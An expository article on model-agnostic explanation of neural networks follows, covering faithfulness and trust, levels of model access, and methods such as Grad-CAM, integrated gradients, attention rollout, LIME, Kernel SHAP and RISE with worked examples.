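# Model-agnostic explanation of neural networks: methods, tests and trust

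## Neural networks, explanations and the kinds of trust at stake

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns neural networks, the models behind most current image recognition, translation and text generation. Even the designers of a network usually cannot say why a given input produced a given output. One proposed remedy is a model-agnostic explainability pipeline, a fixed series of steps that takes a trained network and some data and returns explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the same steps should work on any network. The explanations are meant to help people know when to rely on the network.

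### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. The function is a chain of simpler functions, the layers. With x for the input and L for the number of layers, the usual notation, which *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) also follows, is

f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1

where the small circle means "after". Layer 1 turns the input into a list of numbers, layer 2 turns that list into another list, and so on until layer L gives the output. For an image classifier the input is the colour values of the pixels. The output is one score for each class (dog, cat, ship), which a last step usually converts into probabilities that add up to one.

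A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. Each number comes from a single unit, or neuron, which multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, typically one that replaces negative values with zero. Without the non-linear step, the whole chain of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Anyone who has the network's files can read their activations, but a user who sends in a picture and gets back a label never sees them.

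A gradient measures how strongly one number in the chain responds to a tiny change in another. The gradient of the dog score with respect to a pixel is the value that the change in the score divided by the change in the pixel approaches as the change in the pixel shrinks towards zero. Training uses gradients to reduce the network's error. The procedure feeds the network a labelled example, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would respond to each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The weights stay fixed after training, but the backward calculation still works, and many explanation methods use it to find the pixels or hidden activations to which the dog score is most sensitive.

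A network's architecture is the plan of which kinds of layer it has and how they connect. Experiments on images often use two families of architecture. Convolutional networks, which include the commonly tested ResNets, slide small windows of weights across the picture, so each number in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and numbers in deeper layers depend on gradually wider areas. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and treats them the way a language model treats words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tiles of 16 by 16, and the paper's smallest model represents each tile as a list of 768 numbers through 12 layers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention can mix information from any tile with any other, so even the first layer can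 combine information from opposite corners of the picture.

A network's architecture affects what its hidden layers contain. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the activations of ResNets, which are convolutional, and vision transformers layer by layer, using a measure of how similarly two layers group the same pictures. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer, and the transformer's final third did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet. Training data also mattered. The early layers of large transformers combined local and global information after training on about 300 million images, but did not learn to work locally after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Reading the middle layer therefore gives different kinds of information in different networks, which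 complicates any pipeline meant to work on all of them.

### A classifier that relies on the wrong thing

Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of animals, and nearly all the dog photographs come from one source, which stamps a small coloured patch in the corner. Training rewards only correct labels, and the patch is easier to detect than a dog, so the classifier learns to rely on the patch. It does very well on new photographs from the same sources, but it misses dogs without a patch and labels cats with a patch as dogs.

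Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates one with a toy network that sorts stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures arranged the same way, but did no better than guessing once the experimenters removed the link between shape and position. It had learned to use position, and the training data gave it no way to tell that shape was the intended cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recreates the patched-dog case with real photographs. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, put coloured squares into pictures of clothing to imitate the marks and border artefacts found in skin-lesion images.

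Accuracy on ordinary test pictures cannot expose the patch, because the test pictures have it too. An explanation might.

### What counts as an explanation

Interpretability has no agreed definition. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, define it as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human can understand, and add that these terms should come from what people already know about the task. Image regions, colours, textures and objects are better terms than pixels; for text, the natural unit is the word. The survey also ranks explanations by how explicit they are. For the patch classifier, the least explicit would be a handful of training pictures that resemble the one in question. Next would be a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output; here it would be a heat map highlighting the corner.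 A description of what some hidden unit responds to would be more explicit, and the most explicit would be a rule such as "if there is a coloured patch in the corner, answer 'dog'". A heat map shows that the corner matters, but the viewer has to guess whether the colour, the shape or the position is responsible.

Some writers distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use the first for understanding why a system gave an output and the second for understanding how it works internally. Zhang and colleagues treat the words as synonyms, and usage in the field is too loose for readers to rely on the difference.

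A firmer distinction is between post-hoc explanations and models that people can read from the start. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method, after training, to account for a network that wasn't designed to be legible. Readable models include small decision trees and linear models, where the prediction is a weighted sum of features and the weights are the explanation. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) argue that post-hoc methods are inherently rationalisations. They note that these methods estimate how much each feature counted, although most networks contain no such quantities, and that when features are correlated, several different explanations fit the observed behaviour equally well. Their own networks compute new weights for each input and use them in a simple sum, so the prediction is calculated directly from the explanation.

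That is a serious objection to model-agnostic explanation, but building a network to be readable does not guarantee that its explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that claims of inherent interpretability need testing. They cite attention weights, which many researchers accepted as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them. Similarly, one variant of Lobet and Chiaromonte's design classified toy shapes accurately, but its built-in explanations picked out the relevant shapes at close to chance level. And an organisation that has already bought or deployed a network can only use post-hoc explanations.

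Explanations also differ in reach. A local explanation concerns one prediction, a global one the model's behaviour in general, and there are intermediate cases, such as an explanation for a group of similar inputs. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, give simple formulas for both ends. Let M(x) be the probability that the model assigns to "dog" for picture x, and let x̃ be the same picture with some concept c, here the patch, masked out. Then

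local score of c = M(x) − M(x̃)

and the global score is the average of the local scores over a set of pictures (50 in their experiments), which they then divide by the spread of those scores so that erratic concepts rank low. If masking the patch cuts the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.30, the local score is 0.65. The average needs more care. Tokas and colleagues take it over pictures that show the concept strongly. Had they averaged over a collection in which one photograph in ten has the patch, the same classifier would score about 0.065, and the patch would look unimportant. A global explanation is always global over some set of inputs.

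### The steps of a pipeline

Most explainability pipelines involve the same decisions, even when their mathematics differs. The first is how much access to the model the method will require. The method of Tokas and colleagues needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a network behind a company's web service, whereas any method that uses gradients or activations needs the network itself.

The next step is to choose the terms in which the explanation will describe the input. This choice is easy to overlook, but it limits every later step. If the only terms are ears, tails and fur, the explanation cannot identify a coloured patch, however good the calculations are. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, scores whole words by default because people find it hard to interpret the fragments into which such models split text.

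The pipeline then computes the explanation. For feature attribution, Poché and colleagues reduce ten methods to a common sequence: make altered copies of the input, run the model or compute its gradients on them, and combine the results into one score per part. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small change to the input, so it is the limiting case of covering up a region. The two methods can still disagree. If the dog score has levelled off near its maximum, a tiny change to the patch barely moves it and the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the whole patch would flip the answer. The library's attribution methods typically need 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, which takes seconds. Its methods for finding concepts, meaning patterns in a layer's activations that people can recognise and name, take minutes to hours.

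The fourth step is to check the result, for instance by deleting the parts with the highest scores and seeing whether the output falls. Practitioners often skip this step. Of the five attribution libraries that Poché and colleagues compare, two, including the widely used SHAP, have no measure of whether the explanation matches the model.

Last, a reader, who may be an engineer, a doctor or a loan applicant, looks at the explanation, displayed for example as a heat map, a highlighted sentence or a ranked list. Poché and colleagues describe an engineer debugging a classifier of emotions in text. The highlighted words look reasonable, but the predictions keep being wrong. The engineer returns to the second step, switches from words to concepts, and notices that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated. Further checks reveal the cause: two data sources numbered the emotions differently. The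 scenario is invented, but it shows realistically how people use these tools, repeating the steps several times and treating the explanation as a lead to investigate.

### Trust felt and trust deserved

Papers on explanation often give "increasing trust" as their aim. That would be the wrong aim for the patch classifier, which people ought to trust less.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model. A person trusts a model if they believe it will do a particular thing and accept the risk that it may not. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact do that thing. They call the particular thing a contract and insist that people state it. The patch classifier is trustworthy under the contract "label more photographs from these same sources" but not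 under "recognise dogs", so the question of whether to trust it can't be answered until a contract is stated.

Trusting a model more than it deserves leads to misuse, and trusting it too little leads to disuse, where people ignore a tool that would have helped them. Trust is warranted when people rely on a model only as much as its reliability for the task justifies. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give a stricter, causal definition, in which trust is warranted only if making the model better or worse would change that trust. Their example is a program with a polished interface. A well-funded developer may produce both a polished interface and an accurate model, so the two tend to go together. But a user whose confidence comes from the interface would feel just as confident if the model got worse, so that confidence is unwarranted even when the model is good. The causal definition is also practical,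 because experimenters can degrade a model on purpose and see whether people's trust drops.

They describe two routes to warranted trust, both familiar from medicine. A patient may trust a doctor who explains the diagnosis and cites respectable studies, or one who has a long record of being right. For models, the first route is explanation, which requires that the user understand the model's actual reasoning and find it acceptable. The second is test results, which are reliable only to the extent that the test cases match the cases to come. The patch classifier passes its tests because they lack this match.

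An explanation can also help without changing the overall level of trust. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, but whose errors follow a pattern. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a user can rely on the model for some inputs and ignore it for the rest. Likewise, a person who knows about the patch can predict fairly well which photographs the classifier will get wrong.

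### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg, who urged the field to distinguish the two, observe that an explanation can have one without the other. If a model answers "dog" because of a patch in an empty-looking corner of the image, a heat map that outlines the dog is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the corner is more useful because it shows what produced the answer, even though it looks wrong.

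A plausible but unfaithful explanation does harm by removing a warning. Test accuracy did not reveal the classifier's reliance on the patch, so the explanation may be the last chance to catch it before the classifier is in use. A map that highlights the dog leads the user to believe that the model works for the right reasons, and so to rely on it for dogs without patches, where it fails. The user would have been more cautious with no explanation at all. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe the same problem in cancer detection, where a network relies on irrelevant artefacts in a scan while a post-hoc method highlights plausible tissue. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this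 setting. Language models add a further danger because they can produce fluent reasons for their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such persuasive reasons can hide spurious correlations.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew what the model was doing would not need the explanation. When viewers approve of a heat map, they are comparing it with how they would recognise a dog. Better decisions by users who see an explanation are also weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept answers with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve,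 although none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Such a system would be useful, but it would not help anyone find the patch.

Developers also cannot get faithfulness by training for plausibility. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks so that their heat maps would concentrate on the object, the maps improved more reliably than the networks' behaviour did. Faithfulness needs its own tests, which are indirect because nobody has a correct account of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. A heat map of the patch classifier could show the dog's outline imprecisely and still be faithful enough if it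 ranked the patch first.

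## What "model-agnostic" means: three levels of access to a model

The access a pipeline needs determines which models it can explain, and writers have used "model-agnostic" for pipelines that need very different levels of access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, use the word strictly, for methods that explain a trained model as a black box, without using anything inside it. Such a method may change the input and observe how the output changes, fit a simple, readable model to the black box's outputs, or do both, as their own method, LIME, does.

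### The 2016 argument

The paper argues against restricting machine learning to models that people can read from the start, such as short rule lists. Its five arguments follow from separating the explanation from the model.

When a separate method provides the explanation, the model can be as complex as the task requires. A readable model that judges the sentiment of English sentences is hard to imagine, because the vocabulary is too large for a short list of rules and words interact, as in negation. A separate method can also adapt the explanation to its reader. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. The size of a rule-based model has to be fixed in advance, whereas a separate method can give both a short and a long explanation of the same model. The explanation can also use different features from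 the model. A network may represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that means nothing to a reader, while the explanation scores the words themselves.

The other two arguments are practical. Organisations often replace their models, and with readable models the users may have to learn a new kind of explanation each time. A black-box method keeps the same display, so a designer choosing between an old model and a new one can also compare their explanations side by side. The paper demonstrates this with the sentence "This is not bad." and two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression that adds up a weight for each word and a neural network that works on sentence embeddings. Both explanations are bar charts of word weights. The network's chart gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the two words together produce the positive answer. The charts are easy to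 compare, but separate word weights cannot represent a combination, so a reader who sees "bad" scored as positive could well conclude that the network handles the word incorrectly.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an overall picture of a very complex model may be out of reach, and that explanations of single predictions may contradict one another, since a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different contexts. They add that some fields may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, which could rule out black boxes. Explanations are also harder to act on without access to the model's internals. Someone who finds that the dog classifier relies on a coloured patch can remove the patch from the data, but more complex corrections are easier to make when the user can access the model's parts.

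Most of this supports explaining models after training in general, and much of it also applies to methods that read gradients. Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs have a further advantage when the models being compared or considered as replacements include one without useful gradients, such as a random forest, or one whose internals are inaccessible.

### How the word loosened

Some later surveys kept the strict sense. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, hold that a method cannot be agnostic if it exploits the internal features peculiar to one kind of model. They judge a method by the information it uses, regardless of which kind of model it was built for. Trepan, a 1996 program that turns neural networks into decision trees, only queries the network, so it could explain any other black box as well. Camburu (2020),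 in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, likewise defines model-agnostic methods as those that assume "access only to querying the target model".

Others define "model-agnostic" by the range of models a method applies to. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a 2025 review of explanation for models that combine images, text and other data, describes model-agnostic methods as generally applicable to any network architecture for the same task. It adds that observing inputs and outputs is a way to achieve this, so methods that use more than black-box access might also qualify. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) call their method model-agnostic although it works through every operation inside the network.

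### Queries, gradients and activations

Three levels of access separate these uses.

At the lowest level of access, a query-only method submits inputs and reads outputs. It assumes that the user can send as many altered inputs as the method needs, that the outputs are detailed enough to register a change, and that the altered inputs are still meaningful as inputs to the model. Such a method can be applied to any type of model, but not in every situation. Guidotti and colleagues point out that a user may have only a fixed set of past decisions and no permission to request more. For example, a loan applicant may have only a single refusal letter.

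The next level is gradients, which are calculated backward from the output to the input. This requires an output that changes continuously with the input and is differentiable almost everywhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this. The output of a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and gives no information about the features. A company that offers its network only as a web service also does not usually expose the backward calculation. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, therefore classes SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, as "not model agnostic". But Galinkin also cites a proof that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME give the same explanation on average when both use the same random noise, so an outsider with enough queries can recover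 some of what a gradient would show about the input.

The third level is activations. Here the method needs a network that it can split at a layer:

F(x) = h(g(x))

where g is everything up to the chosen layer, h is everything after it, and g(x) is the activation that the method reads. The split has to be complete. If a connection bypasses the chosen layer, g(x) no longer determines the output, and an explanation based on it will miss whatever took the other route. Networks for images and text are the usual subjects, but *SliceGX* (2025) does the same with graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes and the links between them. It keeps the first few layers of a trained network and computes an explanation at each depth, to help diagnose a wrong prediction. Methods that look for concepts also work at this level. Tree ensembles have no such layers, and a web service does not return them.

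Reading activations takes only a forward pass through the network, so a method can use them without gradients. A method can also use gradients without reading activations, and several popular methods need both.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients need only the gradient level. They address the problem of a dog score that has levelled off, where a single gradient misses the patch. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose adding up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x. For images the baseline is often a black picture. The score of feature i is

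(x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dt, with the gradient taken at the point b + t(x − b)

As t goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from black. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in the feature's value.

The paper gives a one-feature example, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline b = 0 and input x = 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives the feature no credit, even though the feature alone caused the change in output. Along the path from baseline to input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output. In general, the scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

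In practice the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations and no changes to the network, so it is very portable. It assumes that a pixel matching the baseline contributes nothing, because the first factor in the formula is zero for that pixel. With a black baseline, a black patch in the corner would therefore score exactly zero, whatever the network did with it. The method also assumes that inputs can change by infinitely small amounts, which words cannot. For text, it computes gradients with respect to the embeddings instead, typically with an embedding of zeros as the baseline, so it needs access to the network's first numerical layer as well as the raw input.

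### Why Grad-CAM needs a spatial map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines gradients with activations. A convolutional layer's activation is a stack of grids, called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because deeper layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow lose information about position.

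Let A_k(i, j) be the number at row i and column j of feature map k, let y be the dog score before its conversion into a probability, and let Z be the number of positions in the grid. The method first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient over all its positions:

w_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over i and j

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero, so that only evidence in favour of "dog" remains:

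heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ w_k A_k(i, j)), summed over k

Suppose one feature map responds to the coloured patch and has weight 0.8, while another responds to fur and has weight 0.1. If the first is 5 in the corner and 0 in the centre, and the second is 0 in the corner and 4 in the centre, the heat is 4.0 in the corner and 0.4 in the centre. The heat map is coarse (14 by 14 squares for VGG, a well-known convolutional network), and software stretches it to the size of the photograph. The calculation takes one forward run and part of a backward one.

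An earlier method, CAM, worked only on networks that average their last feature maps and pass the averages directly to the output. Grad-CAM does not require this design or any retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues say it applies to "any CNN-based network", including networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures.

But the formulas require more than gradients and activations. They display the total for position (i, j) at the matching place in the image, so the numbers at that position have to describe that part of the image. They also apply one weight to a whole feature map, so the map has to represent the same feature at every position. Convolution meets both requirements because it slides the same window of weights across the image.

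A network can also keep such a grid without convolution. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared networks that classify faults on silicon wafers. One was a Swin transformer, which computes self-attention within small windows and merges neighbouring tiles between stages. Its last stage is still a grid, so Grad-CAM runs on it, although the grid was only 2 by 2 for the study's 64-by-64-pixel images. Grad-CAM needs a spatial feature map, so whether a network is convolutional or a transformer is a poor guide to whether the method will work.

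### Why attention rollout needs global attention

Attention rollout uses no gradients. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed it for the attention matrices that a transformer computes in every layer. A transformer treats its input as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and tiles in a picture. In the attention matrix W, the entry in row i and column j is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, so each row adds up to one. Transformers that classify often have an extra class token and compute the answer from it alone.

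The class token's attention in the last layer is a poor guide to the input, because by then every token has absorbed information from others. Rollout traces the mixing back. For layer l it computes

A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R_l = A_l R_(l−1), starting from R_0 = I

I is the identity matrix, which gives each token full weight on itself. It represents the residual connection, the part of a transformer layer that adds a token's old value to its new one. Networks usually have several attention matrices per layer, and rollout averages them. The class token's row of the final R gives the scores.

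In a two-layer example with three tokens (class, corner and centre), the centre gives all its attention to the corner in layer 1, and the other two attend only to themselves. In layer 2 the class token gives all its attention to the centre. Attention in the last layer alone would attribute everything to the centre. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the class token's own starting value. It splits the rest equally between the corner and the centre, 0.25 each, because half of what the centre passed on had come from the corner.

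Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. As a reference, they blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with this reference was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, with gradients as the reference, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13, so the large improvement did not carry over to every model.

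Rollout also leaves out much of what a transformer does. *AtMan* (2023), which explains transformers by manipulating their attention, objects that rollout disregards the output distribution, so its maps for "dog" and "cat" would be identical. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the hidden layers' contents change.

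The multiplication works only if every layer has a matrix that relates all the tokens to one another. Swin lacks such a matrix because its attention stays within windows, and Jia and colleagues note that the separate window matrices define no path across the whole image. Swin also has no class token whose row could be read. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) lists rollout as undefined on six of the seven vision transformers in its benchmark. In language models that write text, each word can attend only to earlier ones, which biases rollout towards the start. Abnar and Zuidema recommend a correction before using rollout on these models.

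### Swapping the model

Suppose someone built a pipeline for the dog classifier when it was a VGG network. The pipeline loads the network's files, divides the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid, and computes Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. It then blacks out the highest-scoring squares to see whether the dog score falls, and lays the heat map over the photograph. The table shows what happens to each step when the model changes.

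| Step | Vision transformer | Tree ensemble | Language model behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the model's internals | Works | Loads trees, which have no layers and no useful gradients | Impossible |
| Describe the input as a grid of squares | Works | Works if the input is still a picture | Needs words or sentences instead |
| Compute Grad-CAM | Needs a rearrangement and a new choice of layer | Fails | Fails |
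| Delete the top-scoring parts and query again | Works | Works | Works with deleted words, at a cost per query |
| Show a heat map | Works | Works | Becomes highlighted text |

Grad-CAM needs a grid, but the vision transformer produces a list of tokens. The software therefore drops the class token and arranges the tokens for the 196 tiles in a 14 by 14 grid. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, a guide for programmers, does this in a few lines of code for a model with 145 tokens, which form a 12 by 12 grid once the class token is dropped.

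Choosing the layer is harder. The last layer was a sensible choice for VGG, but *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a standard vision transformer it can produce a nearly blank map. The network computes its answer from the class token alone, so after the last layer the tiles no longer affect the score and their gradients vanish. The user therefore has to pick an earlier point. The paper describes six places within a layer to read activations and two ways of weighting them, which makes 144 versions of "Grad-CAM" over 12 layers, and it counts further variants. For one photograph of a terrier, some versions highlighted the dog and others its surroundings. With so many versions, a researcher can pick the most convincing picture, even unintentionally.

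Papers rarely mention the choice. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, Wall and colleagues found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified using the method on transformers or cited earlier work that had explicitly used it that way. A pipeline can therefore still run after a transformer replaces a convolutional network, but what it computes depends on unreported decisions.

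Gradient methods don't work on the tree ensemble because each tree compares features with thresholds, so the output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Suppose a tree outputs 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Integrated gradients would add up to 0, although the output changed by 1. This violates completeness, whose proof requires a continuous function.

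The pipeline's owner can replace Grad-CAM with a query-only method and keep the deletion check and the display. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME explained random forests, nearest-neighbour models and neural networks. If the model is built from trees, the owner can instead use a method that reads them directly. Galinkin describes two ways of estimating Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features by a rule from game theory. Kernel SHAP only queries the model, while Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees. Users interpret the scores from both in the same way, so they can apply what they learned from one to the other, even though Tree SHAP doesn't work on neural networks.

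Switching to the language model changes the task as well as the model, which goes beyond the "same task" that *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* specifies. The pipeline's owner has to choose new terms for the input and a new number to explain, since the model returns text instead of a dog score. That number could be the probability of one particular answer, if the service provides it. Otherwise, the owner can send the model the same question many times and count how often it gives that answer.

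The number of model runs a method needs may then determine whether it is practical. *AtMan* puts this number at several hundred thousand for LIME and SHAP, which it considers impractical for large language models. Poché and colleagues give a far lower figure of 10 to 100 runs as typical for their library. The number depends heavily on how finely the user divides the input, since scoring ten sentences takes far fewer queries than scoring 300 words. The company that runs the service faces none of these limits because it can read every gradient and activation of the same model. The level of access therefore depends as much on who is studying the model as on the model itself.

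### Model-agnostic or architecture-general?

Lee and Millan Arias make a good case for the looser usage. They study layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it so that the total stays the same. Older software attached the rules for this division to large components such as attention blocks, so every new component needed a new rule. One library for transformers requires its own modified copy of each supported model.

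DynamicLRP attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software already records these operations to compute gradients, but it does not always store the numbers the rules need. For example, the gradient of a sum is 1 whatever the two terms are, so the software discards the terms. DynamicLRP then has to postpone dividing relevance between them until it can recover them from further back in the network. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 recorded steps in 15 architectures, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and Mamba, a language model without attention. None of the 15 needed its own code. An engineer who works only with neural networks and has their files can therefore replace the network without changing the pipeline, which is what "model-agnostic" seems to promise.

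But readers who learned the term from the 2016 paper will expect more than that. They could not use DynamicLRP to compare a neural network with a random forest, or to explain a model behind an API. Claims of generality also go out of date as new architectures appear, unless the method only needs to query the model. Abnar and Zuidema called rollout "task/architecture agnostic" in 2020, but in the next sentence limited it to architectures that use self-attention. Swin, which appeared the following year, uses self-attention throughout, yet rollout cannot run on it.

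"Architecture-general" is therefore a more accurate name for pipelines that read internals. It conveys that a method works on a range of architectures, but not on all of them, and it prompts the user to ask what the method requires of each one. The name also doesn't imply that these methods are inferior to query-only ones. Camburu, who reserves "model-agnostic" for query-only methods, notes that they apply more widely but may be less accurate, because they can pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that don't reflect the model's internal workings.

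## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone

The user first divides the input into words or image regions. A query-only pipeline then runs the model on copies of the input with some of these parts missing, and either fits a simple model to the outputs or averages them to get one score per part. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE all work this way, but they differ in how they make the copies and combine the outputs.

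### LIME: a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the premise that a model too complex to imitate everywhere may still be simple near one input. Let z be a list of ones and zeros, one per part, where 1 means that the part is present. Let f(z) be the model's output for the matching copy. LIME looks for a surrogate model g, usually a weighted sum of the parts, that minimises

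Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the sampled copies and measures how badly g imitates the model. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more weight to copies close to the original, where D is a copy's distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and in the paper it is a fixed limit on how many parts may have a nonzero weight. The weights of g are the explanation.

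LIME treats words as the parts of a text and superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, as the parts of an image. It removes a superpixel by greying it out. For each copy of the input, it randomly chooses how many parts to keep and then which ones.

The paper includes a real counterpart to the patch classifier, a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of unseen posts. Without examining the model's internals, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

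### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

LIME's users have to choose σ and the distance measure, and no theory tells them how. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced these choices with Shapley values. The players in the game are the M parts of the input, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. The Shapley value of part i is

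φ_i = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

summed over every set S that leaves out i, where |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula is easier to understand as a procedure. Put the parts in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when part i joins. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each part of the input one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the sum of the scores plus the output for an empty input equals the prediction. Second, a part that is missing from the input scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whichever other parts are present, that part's score does not fall.

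The exact calculation needs an output for every subset of parts. Twenty words have about a million subsets, and the 196 tiles of a photograph about 10^59. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but drops the penalty and gives a copy with s parts present the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With ten parts, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has about 0.0014. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, a study of models that combine images and text, gives the reason: the 2026 paper notes that a single part's effect is most visible in very small and very large subsets. For the empty and the complete copy the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match the model exactly on both. If the software evaluates every subset, the regression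 returns the exact Shapley values.

### RISE: an average of random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did without a surrogate model. Their method covers the photograph with random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's confidence in the class when it sees the masked picture. The score of pixel p is

score(p) = [1 / (N × m)] × Σ f(x masked by M_i) × M_i(p)

where N is the number of masks, M_i(p) is how visible mask i leaves the pixel, and m is the average visibility. To make a mask, the software fills a grid of 7 by 7 cells with zeros and ones at random, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random amount. Masking each pixel separately would allow far too many combinations to sample well, and tiny scattered changes can swing a network's output.

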